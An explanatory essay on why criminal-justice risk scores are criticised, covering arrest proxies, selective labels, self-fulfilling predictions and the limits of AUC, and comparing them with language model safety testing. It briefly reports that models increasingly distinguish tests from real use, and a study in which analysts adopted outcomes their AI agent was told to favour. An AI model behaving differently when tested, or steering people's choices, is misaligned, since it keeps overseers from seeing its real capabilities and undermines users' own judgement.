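# Why algorithmic risk assessment tools are criticised as unreliable, and what follows for assessing the risks of language models

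## What risk instruments are and what their critics say

A risk instrument is a fixed procedure that turns recorded facts about a person into a score for the chance of some future event. Judges consult these scores when deciding whom to release before trial, and prison, probation and parole staff use them to decide how closely to supervise someone. Hospitals and welfare offices use similar scores. Researchers have had more material to study in criminal justice, partly because outcomes such as whether a defendant appears in court are comparatively easy to check. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) give this as a reason for concentrating on risk scores in *Man and Machine*, their review of AI in judging.

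Critics say that these scores predict less well than their makers claim, and often call them "unreliable". Judging that complaint requires some understanding of how the instruments work. They are usually simpler than the word "algorithm" suggests.

### A small instrument

The table below scores a defendant's chance of a new arrest before trial. The points for age and a pending charge come from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), the scoring sheet of an instrument that American courts use. The rest of the table is invented.

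| Recorded fact | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Age at current arrest | 23 or older | 0 |
| | 22 or younger | 2 |
| Prior arrests | None | 0 |
| | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| | 3 or more | 2 |
| Another charge pending at the time of arrest | No | 0 |
| | Yes | 3 |

The total runs from 0 to 7. A score of 0 or 1 counts as low risk, 2 to 4 as medium, and 5 to 7 as high. A 21-year-old with one prior arrest and no pending charge gets 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 points, which is medium. The same person at 23, with an unchanged record, gets 1 point, which is low. A 40-year-old with three prior arrests and a pending charge gets 0 + 2 + 3 = 5 points, which is high.

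In a real instrument the points come from old cases. A developer collects the records of many defendants whose outcomes are already known, looks for the facts that went with a new arrest, and fits a formula to them. A common choice is logistic regression, which for a chance of arrest *p* has the form

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + b_3x_3$$

Each *x* is a recorded fact (1 if a charge is pending, 0 if not), and each *b* is a weight that the fitting procedure sets to match the old cases. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of arrest. Raising *e* to the power of a weight gives the odds ratio, the factor by which the odds multiply when that fact is present. The developer then rounds to whole numbers so that a clerk can add them up. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the makers of the Public Safety Assessment seem to have rounded the odds ratios rather than the weights.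 If so, that was a rough shortcut, because it is the logarithms of the odds ratios that should be added.

Data from past cases determine only part of an instrument's design. Someone must also choose which outcome to predict and where to set the cut-offs between risk levels. The Colorado Department of Public Safety's *The Level of Service Inventory (LSI)* (2008) shows how cut-offs can differ between agencies using the same 54-item instrument. Colorado's probation service classed scores up to 18 as low risk, while its prison department classed only scores up to 12 as low, so a person who scored 15 was low risk on probation but medium risk in prison. Both agencies classed a score of 29 as high. In the publisher's American norms, 43% of people who scored between 26 and 30 reoffended within a year, so most people at the bottom of the "high" band did not.

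### From parole tables to the Public Safety Assessment

Sociologists were building tables like this a century ago. Schuessler's *Parole Prediction* (1955) traces the idea to a 1923 paper by Hornell Hart, who proposed scoring parole candidates on items that looked promising and working out how often people with each score broke parole. In 1928 Ernest Burgess tried a similar method on the records of 3,000 parolees from three Illinois prisons. He grouped the men on each of 21 items, including type of offence, number of associates and nationality. A man got one point for each item that put him in a group with a lower violation rate than the average, so higher scores indicated lower risk. The violation rate was 1.5% among men with 16 or more points and 76% among those with 2 to 4.

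The rate for the worst group rests on only 25 of the 1,000 men in Burgess's published table. The largest group, 287 men with 7 to 9 points, had a violation rate of 44%, which does not help a parole board much. A researcher named Sanders built a table from 5,683 federal prisoners released in the year to June 1934, then tested it on 2,838 released in the following six months. The rates changed steadily from one risk category to the next in the first group, but erratically in the second. Lloyd Ohlin later found that 12 items predicted violations as well as Burgess's 21.

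The other early argument was over whether a table could replace an expert. The psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, gave the argument its lasting name. Clinical prediction means that a person weighs the facts in their head, and statistical prediction means combining them with a formula. Schuessler describes an early comparison of the two. In 1934 a researcher in Illinois asked several prisoners for their hunches about 150 fellow inmates, on the theory that they knew things that weren't in the files. By 1950 the outcomes for 110 of those men were known. The hunches had been slightly less accurate than Burgess's points, and neither had been much more accurate than assuming that everyone would behave like the average parolee.

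Histories of the field usually sort what came next into four generations. As *Interventions over Predictions* (Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues, 2018) retells it, the first generation consisted of structured clinical evaluations, and the second introduced regression and relied on fixed facts such as age and criminal record. The third added factors that a treatment programme might change, such as employment or drug use, and the fourth added traits that affect how a person responds to treatment. Burgess's counting table from the 1920s fits this scheme badly. Three later instruments come up often in the arguments about prediction.

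The Level of Service Inventory-Revised, or LSI-R, dates from 1995, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R)*, a US government profile of the tool. An assessor interviews the person for 30 to 45 minutes and fills in 54 items under ten headings. Some headings, such as criminal history, are matters of record, while others, such as companions, leisure, and "attitudes and orientation", call for judgement. The items add up to a total between 0 and 54, which an agency divides into bands and uses to plan supervision and treatment.

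COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial product that Northpointe, now Equivant, first developed in 1998. It uses the answers to 137 questions, including how many of a person's friends use illegal drugs, to produce separate scores from 1 to 10 for general and violent reoffending. The company's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) treats 1 to 4 as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. These scores are ranks, so a judge cannot tell from a score alone how likely a person is to reoffend. A 4 means that about 60% of a comparison group look riskier and 30% look less risky, and the agency that buys the software picks the comparison group.

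The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, is the simplest of the three. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation built it from 1.5 million cases in about 300 jurisdictions (*Public Safety Assessment*, 2016). According to a Stanford Law School fact sheet (2019), the researchers started with hundreds of candidate factors and kept the nine that predicted best: age, the current charge, and seven facts about pending charges, past convictions, past missed court dates and past jail or prison sentences. In most places staff look these up in databases. The PSA produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. Each court system writes its own chart matching scores to release conditions, and the judge may disregard the result.

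All three instruments are essentially sums. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi looked for instruments in use that rely on advanced machine learning and could identify only one, at the Pennsylvania parole board, which used a random forest (a method that combines the predictions of many decision trees). One likely reason is that machine learning is most useful for images, sound and text, which have thousands of inputs related in complex ways, while a criminal record can be reduced to a few numbers.

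Debate centres on COMPAS because its exact formula is secret. Its documentation describes a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest and several subscales. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to reconstruct the formula from Florida records and concluded that the effect of age probably follows a bent line rather than the straight one in the documentation. They could not confirm this without the company's data. They still thought the formula was most likely a sum, and they pointed out that COMPAS is not a modern machine learning method, even though it features in debates about them.

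### Reliability and validity

Reliability, in the strict sense, is agreement between repeated or independent scorings of the same case. If two officers interview the same man and one scores him 18 and the other 27, the instrument has a reliability problem. *Assessing the Inter-Rater Agreement of the Level of Service Inventory Revised (LSI-R)* describes a test of this agreement, in which 167 trainees scored the same written case descriptions. Predictive validity, a separate property, is how well the score forecasts the intended outcome. Researchers can check reliability as soon as they have the scores, but to check predictive validity they have to wait, perhaps two years, to see whether the outcome occurs.

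An instrument can be reliable without predicting accurately. A reoffending score based on shoe size would be very consistent, but it would probably predict poorly. The toy table above should also be reliable, since any two clerks with the same file should get the same total, but that is no evidence that it predicts arrests. Low reliability does undermine prediction, because a score that depends on who does the scoring is a poor basis for any forecast.

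Some risk instruments do have reliability problems. Räz (2022), in *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, examines a Swiss instrument whose raters grade offenders from 0 to 4 on traits such as "striving for dominance". One small independent study found low to medium agreement between raters. Another reported excellent agreement, but Räz does not count it as independent. However, most people who call risk scores unreliable mean that the scores predict badly, which is a complaint about validity rather than about disagreement between raters.

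### Five claims, and the main reply

That complaint bundles together at least five claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. The instrument predicts the wrong outcome. Courts worry about crime, but the records hold arrests and convictions. In 2016 the Arnold Foundation described one PSA score as the likelihood that a person "will commit a new crime". The 2020 scoring sheet has the same points and calls the outcome a new criminal arrest.
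2. The accuracy figure misleads. If fewer than 5% of people reoffend, a rule that predicts that nobody will is right more than 95% of the time. Researchers usually prefer the AUC, a measure of how well a score ranks people, but good ranking does not guarantee calibration, meaning that a predicted 30% comes true about 30% of the time.
3. Independent tests are few, and they come out less favourably. Räz found no independent study at all of how well FOTRES predicts, and cites a survey that found significant bias where designers evaluate their own instruments.
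4. Simple rules do as well. Rudin and colleagues point to models using little more than age and a count of past crimes, which a judge could memorise, and which earlier studies found as accurate as complicated ones.
5. Decisions do not improve. A good forecast changes nothing if the judge ignores it or would have reached the same decision anyway. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions have so far been modest at most.

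An instrument can fail on one of these and pass on the others. It might forecast arrests fairly well but no better than a judge, or beat judges in a simulation without improving their decisions when used as advice. The best-known dispute about COMPAS is about who bears the errors, while the five claims are about how large the errors are, how anyone would know, and whether using the score helps. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that among people who did not go on to reoffend, the software had wrongly marked 45% of black defendants as likely to do so, against 23% of white defendants.

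Defenders mainly reply that somebody has to make the decision anyway, and unaided human judgement may be worse. The Brookings Institution's *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice* supports this with a study of judges in one jurisdiction, some of whom released about half of their defendants and others nearly 90%. The researchers simulated a checklist with two items, age and number of missed court dates, and estimated that judges who followed it would have detained 30% fewer people with no rise in misconduct. This is a serious reply, because it means an instrument only has to do better than unaided judgement. But the study also weakens the case for a 137-question product, since the fourth claim recommends this kind of short checklist. The reply also does little to answer the first claim, because if arrests are a poor stand-in for crime, comparing how well judges and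 formulas predict arrests has the same defect.

### How developers assess a language model

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is also assessed before release. The developer runs capability tests, for instance of whether the model can break into a computer system or help a novice with a dangerous experiment. Safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with rules for marking the answers, measure how often the model complies with harmful requests. In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people try to make the model misbehave. Experts then weigh the results rather than adding up points, and the company decides whether to release the model and with what safeguards. It typically publishes a report. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated safety frameworks, the documents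 that set out how they plan to manage such risks. Because this procedure also uses recorded observations to judge future harm, critics can make the same five claims about it. A test may measure exam answers when the worry is real attacks. A headline score may mislead, and the company often runs the tests on its own product. A much cruder measure might forecast harm equally well, and the release might go ahead whatever the results. The COMPAS questionnaire includes a "lie scale" to check people's answers, and language model testers face a similar problem. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release.

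## Checking what outcome the score predicts

Developers can only fit a risk tool to recorded events, and for courts concerned with crime, those are usually arrests. Eaglin (2017) found in *Constructing Recidivism Risk* that most sentencing tools count an arrest as reoffending, even if prosecutors declined to bring a charge or a court later cleared the person. The developers of Ohio's tools also collected conviction data, but chose arrests largely because convictions come later and would have required a longer study.

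### Arrests as a stand-in for crime

A proxy is a recorded event that researchers use in place of the thing they care about. Arrest is a tolerable proxy for crime if police catch offenders at about the same rate everywhere. Here is an invented case where they don't.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who reoffend | 300 | 300 |
| Share of reoffenders whom police arrest | 60% | 30% |
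| Recorded reoffending | 180 (18%) | 90 (9%) |

A formula fitted to these records will put people in District A at twice the risk of people in District B, although the two groups behave identically and the difference comes entirely from policing. The odds ratio for living in District A is (0.18/0.82) ÷ (0.09/0.91), or about 2.2. If we round it the way the makers of the PSA seem to have rounded theirs, living in District A adds 2 points to a person's score.

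Leaving the district out of the formula only partly corrects the mistake, because criminal records also reflect the difference in policing. At these arrest rates, someone who has committed five offences will have three prior arrests on average in District A and one or two in District B. An ordinary validation study wouldn't catch the mistake. If the developer tests the formula on next year's arrests in the same two districts, the predictions of 18% and 9% will be exactly right.

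The records rank people unfairly because police arrested a larger share of reoffenders in one district than in the other. If police had arrested 60% in both, the records would understate crime but rank people fairly. Real arrest rates also differ by offence and by group. *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, by Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include companies and civil society groups, contrasts bank robbery, which victims nearly always report, with marijuana possession, for which black Americans are much more likely to be arrested than white Americans despite similar rates of use. It suggests correcting arrest data with surveys of victims or of offenders. The correction is easy in the invented case (90 ÷ 0.3 = 300) only because the arrest rate is known. Partnership on AI knew of no instrument built with such a correction.

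Proxies also cause problems outside the courts. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) describes a widely used healthcare algorithm that predicted patients' spending as a stand-in for their medical needs. Its spending predictions appeared well calibrated for both Black and White patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

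Even developers who count arrests may count them over different periods. According to Eaglin, the Ohio tools cover one year, COMPAS about two, Pennsylvania's sentencing tool three, and a Canadian instrument for violent offenders five. Suppose that each year 15% of the people not yet rearrested are rearrested. The group's reoffending rate would be 15% after one year, 28% after two, 39% after three and 56% after five, so a "30% risk" means little unless the period is known.

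State arrest records also leave out arrests made in other states. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission took its arrest data from the state police. Unless a developer adds another source to such data, a man who moves to Ohio and is arrested there will be counted as if he had not been arrested. If 300 of 1,000 people are arrested, but 50 of them had moved to another state first, the recorded rate is 25% instead of 30%, and any trait common among people who move away will look like a sign of low risk.

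### Outcomes that nobody sees

Missing outcomes are a bigger problem when the decision itself removes them. Suppose 50 of 100 defendants with long records would miss court if released, as would 15 of 100 defendants with short records. Judges detain 80 of the long-record group and nobody else. Guards bring detained people to court, so only released people can miss it. Ten of the 20 released defendants with long records miss court, as do 15 of the 100 with short records. The recorded failure rate is therefore 10% for long records and 15% for short ones, and a formula fitted to all 200 cases would wrongly rank the short-record group as the higher risk.

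Dropping the detained people from the calculation fixes the error only if the people released were typical of their group. If they were, ten failures among 20 releases correctly gives 50%. But suppose the judges had released the 20 who came to the hearing with a relative or an employer, and only four of them missed court. The formula would then put the risk for defendants with long records at 20%. A court that relied on that figure to release all 100 would expect 20 missed court dates and get 50.

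The selective labels problem arises when a decision determines whose outcomes are observed. In the notation of *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), the developer of a bail tool wants *P*(*Y* = 1 | *X*), the chance of missing court given the recorded facts *X*, but the data give *P*(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *D* = 1), the chance among people with those facts whom a judge released. Some defendants are ineligible for bail, so there may be no outcomes for anyone like them. Outcomes are also missing when doctors withdraw life support from a comatose patient who might have recovered, or when a developer withholds a language model that might have done no harm.

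Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, measured how much the gap matters in 90,732 Pennsylvania cases from 2016 to 2020. About 3.8% of all defendants failed to appear, but only 0.01% of those denied bail did, mostly because of events such as escape or death. Defendants who had not paid their bail in full usually stayed in jail too, and 99.3% of them appeared. The researchers then trained models to predict failure to appear, handling the detained defendants' cases in five different ways.

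| Treatment of detained people | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|
| Keep the recorded outcome | They would all have appeared if released |
| Mark them all as failures | None of them would have appeared |
| Drop them | They are a random sample of all defendants |
| Drop them, and give more weight to released people who resemble them | The file holds everything that influenced the judge, and everyone had some chance of release |
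| Copy the outcomes of the 52 most similar released people | Similarity on paper means similarity in behaviour |

Nobody can check the right-hand column, because the evidence would have to come from people who stayed in jail. Yet the choice of treatment sometimes changed the predictions more than switching from one kind of model to another did. On the cases with known outcomes, all five treatments did almost equally poorly. Every combination of model and treatment scored between 9 and 12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. A developer could therefore report much the same accuracy with any of the five, even though the choice could give a detained defendant quite different odds.

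### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Researchers can partly remedy this problem where courts assign cases to judges at random. Suppose one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and another releases 60. Random assignment gives them similar defendants, so the lenient judge's cases show what happens to many people whom the strict judge would have detained.

To test a score, a researcher uses it to remove the 30 riskiest of the 90 defendants the lenient judge released. That leaves 60, as many as the strict judge released, and the researcher knows whether each of them missed court. If five did, compared with eight of the strict judge's 60, the score chose better than the strict judge. This method is known as contraction. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls it a heuristic and develops a more formal version that treats the random choice of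 judge as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects the decision but has no other connection with the outcome.

The comparison gives no information about the ten people whom even the lenient judge detained. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with defendants like these in their 2018 study of bail decisions by running simulations under several assumptions about what the judges knew. Another proposal is to assume that defendants whom judges consistently refuse to release would have failed. That may often be correct, but it relies on the judges' opinion in the same cases where one would like to check it.

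Randomising who sees the score doesn't solve the problem either. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analyses a Wisconsin trial that tested whether the PSA improved judges' decisions. When a judge demanded cash bail, the researchers could not observe what the person would have done if released on a signature bond, which is a promise to return.

### When the score changes the outcome

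A score can also change the outcome it predicts. In *Making a Murderer*, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2023) imagine Terrell, an 18-year-old with no record whom an instrument rates as high risk after a drug arrest. The judge relies on the score and gives him five years in prison instead of probation. There a cellmate extorts money from him, and he joins a gang for protection. Within six months of his release he shoots someone for the gang, and a validation study would count the prediction as correct.

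For this to happen, the score has to make the sentence harsher, and the harsher sentence has to make later offending more likely. For the first step, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen point to *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin case in which the judge cited a COMPAS score among his reasons for refusing probation. The court later said it would have imposed the same sentence without considering the score. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen reply that the useful question is what it would have done if the score had been low. For the second step, they cite studies in which people who had been locked up, sometimes only briefly before trial, reoffended more than otherwise similar people who had not.

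Validation against past records can't distinguish between the two kinds of success. In another of their examples, judges have been especially likely to imprison people with blue hair, and prison makes people more likely to offend. Blue hair will then predict reoffending, even in new data, for as long as judges behave the same way.

Acting on a risk score can also change the outcome it predicts. Zhang and Coston report estimates for the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. About 30% of children would be referred to the hotline again if staff did not investigate, and about 20% if they did. Suppose a score correctly gives a group of children a 30% risk of being referred again if staff do not investigate. If staff then investigate every case, only 20% are referred again, and the score seems too high. If a developer lowers it to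 20%, it will understate the risk that children helped by services would face without them.

It is unclear how often scores are self-fulfilling in real courts. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen aim to show that it is possible, and do not claim to have found an actual case. Some of the evidence on prison compares people with similar files, but the judge may have known something that wasn't in them. And if scores have changed decisions only modestly, as the existing trials and reviews suggest, they can't have caused much extra crime in this way. The blue-hair problem is harder to dismiss, because judges' own habits could have put the pattern into the records before anyone built an instrument.

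Khosrowi and van Basshuysen recommend that an instrument give a separate prediction for each possible decision, such as the risk after prison and the risk on probation. They knew of no instrument that did. The recommendation seems right, since a judge is choosing between those decisions, but estimating both risks raises the problem of selective labels again.

### Outcomes that courts record themselves

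Defenders of risk scores can reply that some outcomes don't depend on policing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi trust studies that predict failure to appear in court or breaches of parole conditions more than those that predict arrests. This reply to the two-district problem is good for court dates, because the court knows who appeared. It is weaker for parole conditions, because an officer who orders weekly drug tests will find more breaches than one who orders monthly tests.

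Failure to appear is still a proxy if the worry is that a defendant will flee. Partnership on AI notes that people also miss court because they have a family emergency or no transport. A score fitted to all missed court dates will give higher risks to people with dependants or without a car. A developer could separate these people from those who fled only if the records gave the reason for each absence. Some pretrial instruments, unlike the PSA, also combine missed court dates and new arrests in a single score, which makes it even less clear what the score predicts.

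Better recording does not help with selective labels. The Pennsylvania bail data record court appearances about as directly as such data can, but they can't show whether a jailed defendant would have come to court if released.

### Whether language models choose the right target

Analysts increasingly ask language models to write their prediction code, so the model may choose which outcome to predict. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly told to favour. Zhang and Coston's own study tests whether models detect that past decisions affected the recorded outcomes.

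The researchers gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic three tasks: predicting which children would be referred to a hotline again, how much patients' care would cost, and how much jobseekers would earn. Each request described the data, showed ten rows and asked for code. The intended target was the expected outcome without intervention, written *E*[*Y*(0) | *X*]. A simple way to estimate this is to train only on people who received no intervention, which works if the data include everything that influenced both the decision to intervene and the outcome. The researchers sent every request 30 times, under seven levels of guidance, and collected 9,240 responses. Another language model marked the code without running it. In the main sample of newer models' responses, its marks on whether the code used the right target matched a researcher's in 104 of 105 cases.

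The table shows how often the code was written to predict the right outcome, first with no guidance and then with a short description of how the decision might affect the outcome.

| Task | Six older models, no guidance | Five newer models, no guidance | Older models, description | Newer models, description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0% | 23% | 51% | 100% |
| Healthcare | 0% | 2% | 57% | 99% |
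| Employment | 20% | 78% | 51% | 99% |

When the request spelled out the target, the assumption and the method, both sets of models reached 99 to 100%. Without guidance, the newer models varied considerably. Claude Opus 5.5 got the child welfare target right in 24 of 30 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in none, although 28 of Astra's 30 responses mentioned the problem. Across the newer models, 57% of child welfare responses mentioned the problem but did not fix it in the code, and most of these included a warning that it remained.

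The scores of zero are somewhat harsh, because the child welfare request asked for "a predictive model for re_referred", the name of the recorded variable, so a model that predicted it was following instructions. The near-perfect scores are generous, since the description gives away most of the answer by mentioning that an investigation may have protective effects. Zhang and Coston also suspect that the employment results were better because the dataset is well known to researchers and may have appeared in the models' training data.

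The study leaves out the choice of proxy. A healthcare response could get full marks for predicting what a patient would cost without extra care, even though it predicts cost instead of illness.

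## Reading the accuracy figures

Comparing risk scores with known outcomes can produce half a dozen different figures, and people tend to call all of them "accuracy". ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which explains the methods behind its 2016 story, reports that COMPAS correctly predicted reoffending 61% of the time. The counts in the same document show that 65% of the tool's predictions came true. Both figures are right, because they measure different things. The first is the share of people rated medium or high risk who reoffended, and the second is the share of correct predictions among all defendants, including those rated low risk.

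### Counting hits and misses

Most of these figures depend on a cut-off, above which the instrument flags a person as high risk. Everyone then falls into one of four groups.

| | Reoffended | Did not reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | True positives (TP) | False positives (FP) |
| Not flagged | False negatives (FN) | True negatives (TN) |

The common measures are all ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
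|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) ÷ everyone | Share of people who reoffended |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) ÷ everyone | Share of predictions that came true |
| Sensitivity | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | Share of reoffenders whom the instrument flagged |
| Specificity | TN ÷ (TN + FP) | Share of non-reoffenders whom it did not flag |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | Share of flagged people who reoffended |

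The false positive rate is 1 minus the specificity, and the false negative rate is 1 minus the sensitivity. A false positive rate of 30% means that the instrument flagged 30% of the people who did not reoffend, not that 30% of its flags were wrong. A judge looking at a flagged defendant needs the PPV, because nobody yet knows whether that defendant will reoffend.

### One instrument at three base rates

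Take an invented instrument with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 70%, and use it on three populations.

| | Base rate 48% | Base rate 11% | Base rate 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Reoffenders | 480 | 110 | 100 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 288 | 66 | 60 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 156 | 267 | 299,970 |
| PPV | 65% | 20% | 0.02% |
| Accuracy | 65% | 69% | 70% |
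| Accuracy of predicting that nobody reoffends | 52% | 89% | 99.99% |

With *p* for the base rate, the PPV is

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

At a base rate of 48%, about two in three flagged people reoffend. At a base rate of 11%, only one in five do, because there are far more non-reoffenders who can be flagged by mistake. Accuracy still rises slightly. When few people reoffend, accuracy nearly equals specificity, and even a rule that flags nobody has perfect specificity.

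The instrument still provides some information when the base rate is 11%. People it flags are about three times as likely to reoffend as people it doesn't (20% versus under 7%). That may be good enough for deciding whom to offer a place on a treatment programme, but it's a poor basis for locking someone up.

If the event occurs in 1 in 10,000 cases, only about one flag in 5,000 is correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from 30% to about 0.006%. The same arithmetic applies to any very rare event, including rare failures of language models.

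The table uses the same sensitivity and specificity for every base rate, but both may vary with the base rate. For example, a population with few reoffenders might consist mostly of older people with short records, who are harder to tell apart.

### Measuring how well a score ranks people

The AUC avoids choosing a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, with ties counting as half:

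$$\text{AUC} = P(S_1 > S_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S_1 = S_0)$$

Here *S*₁ is the reoffender's score and *S*₀ is the non-reoffender's. Suppose two reoffenders scored 8 and 5, and three non-reoffenders scored 6, 3 and 2. Pairing each reoffender with each non-reoffender gives six pairs. The reoffender has the higher score in five of them, all except 5 against 6, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

AUC is short for "area under the curve", which describes another way to calculate the same number. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the cut-off moves from the top of the scale to the bottom, and the AUC is the area under it. If the invented instrument's scores follow a normal distribution with equal spread in both groups, its AUC is about 0.71. That would be respectable for a sentencing tool. In *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*,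 Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022) report values from 0.57 to 0.75 in the larger independent studies.

With those scores, the AUC is 0.71 wherever the court sets the cut-off, but the consequences vary a good deal. These are the results for 1,000 people at a base rate of 11%.

| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | People flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 85% | 40% | 627 | 15% |
| Middle | 60% | 70% | 333 | 20% |
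| High | 31% | 90% | 123 | 28% |

### What the AUC leaves out

Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues (2023), in *The Misuse of AUC*, object that agencies usually pick a formula by its AUC and choose the cut-offs afterwards. The cut-off determines how many people the court wrongly flags for each reoffender it misses, which is a question of policy. If *C*_FN is the cost of missing a reoffender and *C*_FP the cost of wrongly flagging someone, the total cost of the errors is

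$$C_{FN} \times FN + C_{FP} \times FP$$

In the table above, moving from the middle cut-off to the high one results in 178 fewer false flags but 32 more missed reoffenders. The move is worthwhile unless a missed reoffender is at least 5.5 times as bad as a false flag. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites estimates of that ratio ranging from 2.6 to more than 15. Reasonable people could therefore choose either cut-off, and the AUC doesn't help them decide between the two.

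PATTERN is a risk assessment tool for US federal prisoners, and its scores affect how they can earn earlier release. According to Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, the Department of Justice has changed the tool's cut-offs several times, partly to reduce racial disparities.

A higher AUC doesn't guarantee higher accuracy either. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues give an example with two scores for ten people, listed here from lowest score to highest. R stands for a reoffender and N for anyone else.

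| | Ranking | AUC | Accuracy at the best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score C | N N N R N R N R R R | 0.88 | 80% |
| Score D | N N N N R R R R N R | 0.84 | 90% |

Score D ranks one non-reoffender above four reoffenders. That puts four of the 25 pairs in the wrong order, but the best cut-off gets only one person wrong. Score C puts only three pairs in the wrong order, but even its best cut-off gets two people wrong. *Schroedinger's Threshold* (2024) likewise warns that the AUC may not predict how accurate a model will be in use.

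Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues also estimate the error rate behind a given AUC. PATTERN's score for violent rearrest had an AUC of 0.77 to 0.78 in a sample where 15% of people were rearrested for violence. They estimate that this corresponds on average to an error rate of about 7.5%, which the tool could reach while misclassifying half of the people rearrested. This estimate looks too low because it treats all possible mistakes as equally likely, whereas in practice most mistakes occur near the cut-off. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread among people who were and weren't rearrested, no cut-off brings the error rate below about 14%, compared with 15% for predicting that nobody will be rearrested for violence.

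Sampling error is another problem. If a study of 500 people finds an AUC of 0.71, the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.76 when 48% of them reoffended, and 0.63 to 0.79 when 11% did. Small differences in AUC between instruments may therefore be due to chance, especially when the outcome is rare.

An AUC can also be the same for two groups when a tool's error rates for them differ widely. In a 2020 report, the Justice Department called PATTERN "a neutral assessment tool" because its AUCs for different racial groups were nearly equal. ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS shows why that is not enough to establish neutrality. ProPublica measured ranking with concordance, a relative of the AUC that accounts for how soon people reoffend, and got 62.5% for white defendants and 62.3% for black defendants. Their false positive rates were 23% and 45%, respectively.

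### Why people still rely on it

People often cite the AUC when someone challenges an instrument. Arguments about the "accuracy" of COMPAS in *State v. Loomis* relied on it, as did much of Northpointe's reply to ProPublica. ProPublica also used it, quoting Northpointe's rule of thumb that an AUC of 0.70 or more is usually satisfactory and one between 0.60 and 0.70 is low to moderate. It pointed out that COMPAS had fallen short of the satisfactory level, with a concordance of 63.6%. Northpointe's own study had found 68%.

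The AUC is probably attractive partly because it gives both sides a single number without making anyone state how many wrongful detentions they would accept to prevent one crime. But people disagree about what counts as a good value. By Northpointe's rule, 0.65 is low to moderate, while HireVue, a company that sells hiring software, has described anything above 0.60 as distinguishing "fairly well". PATTERN's developers called it "15% more predictive" than other tools because its AUCs were about 15% higher than the other tools' average. An AUC of 0.78 is about 15% higher than one of 0.68, but it is more than 50% higher if both are measured from 0.5, the value for chance, so neither percentage means much.

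Baker, Bosch and colleagues (2024), who have used the AUC in many of their own papers on education, defend it in *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*, a reply to Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues. They object to judging the AUC by accuracy, since accuracy depends heavily on the base rate and treats both kinds of error as equally bad. This is a fair point. In the three-population table, accuracy rose from 65% to 70% as the flags became almost worthless, while the AUC would have stayed at 0.71.

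If Ohio and Florida have different base rates, a researcher can't use accuracy to compare how well an instrument ranks people in the two states. The researcher can use the AUC, because it doesn't depend on the base rate and chance is 0.5 in both places. The AUC is also useful early in a project, when a developer has several candidate formulas and no agreed cut-off. If only some cut-offs are realistic, Baker and colleagues suggest a partial AUC, which measures the area under only that part of the curve.

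They are less convincing when they say that accuracy, unlike the AUC, has no direct formula for a confidence interval. Accuracy on a fixed test sample is a proportion, and textbooks give several formulas for a proportion's confidence interval.

Covering every cut-off also has a drawback. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) proves that the AUC is equivalent to accuracy averaged over a range of base rates. The user doesn't choose how much weight each base rate gets, and the weights differ from one model to another. Even if a hospital knows that about 5% of its patients have a disease, the AUC depends partly on how the test would do if half of them had it.

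The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues accept that the right set of measures may include the AUC. Baker and colleagues agree that no single value is good enough for every use, that nobody should report the AUC alone, and that it does not measure calibration.

### Good ranking with the wrong probabilities

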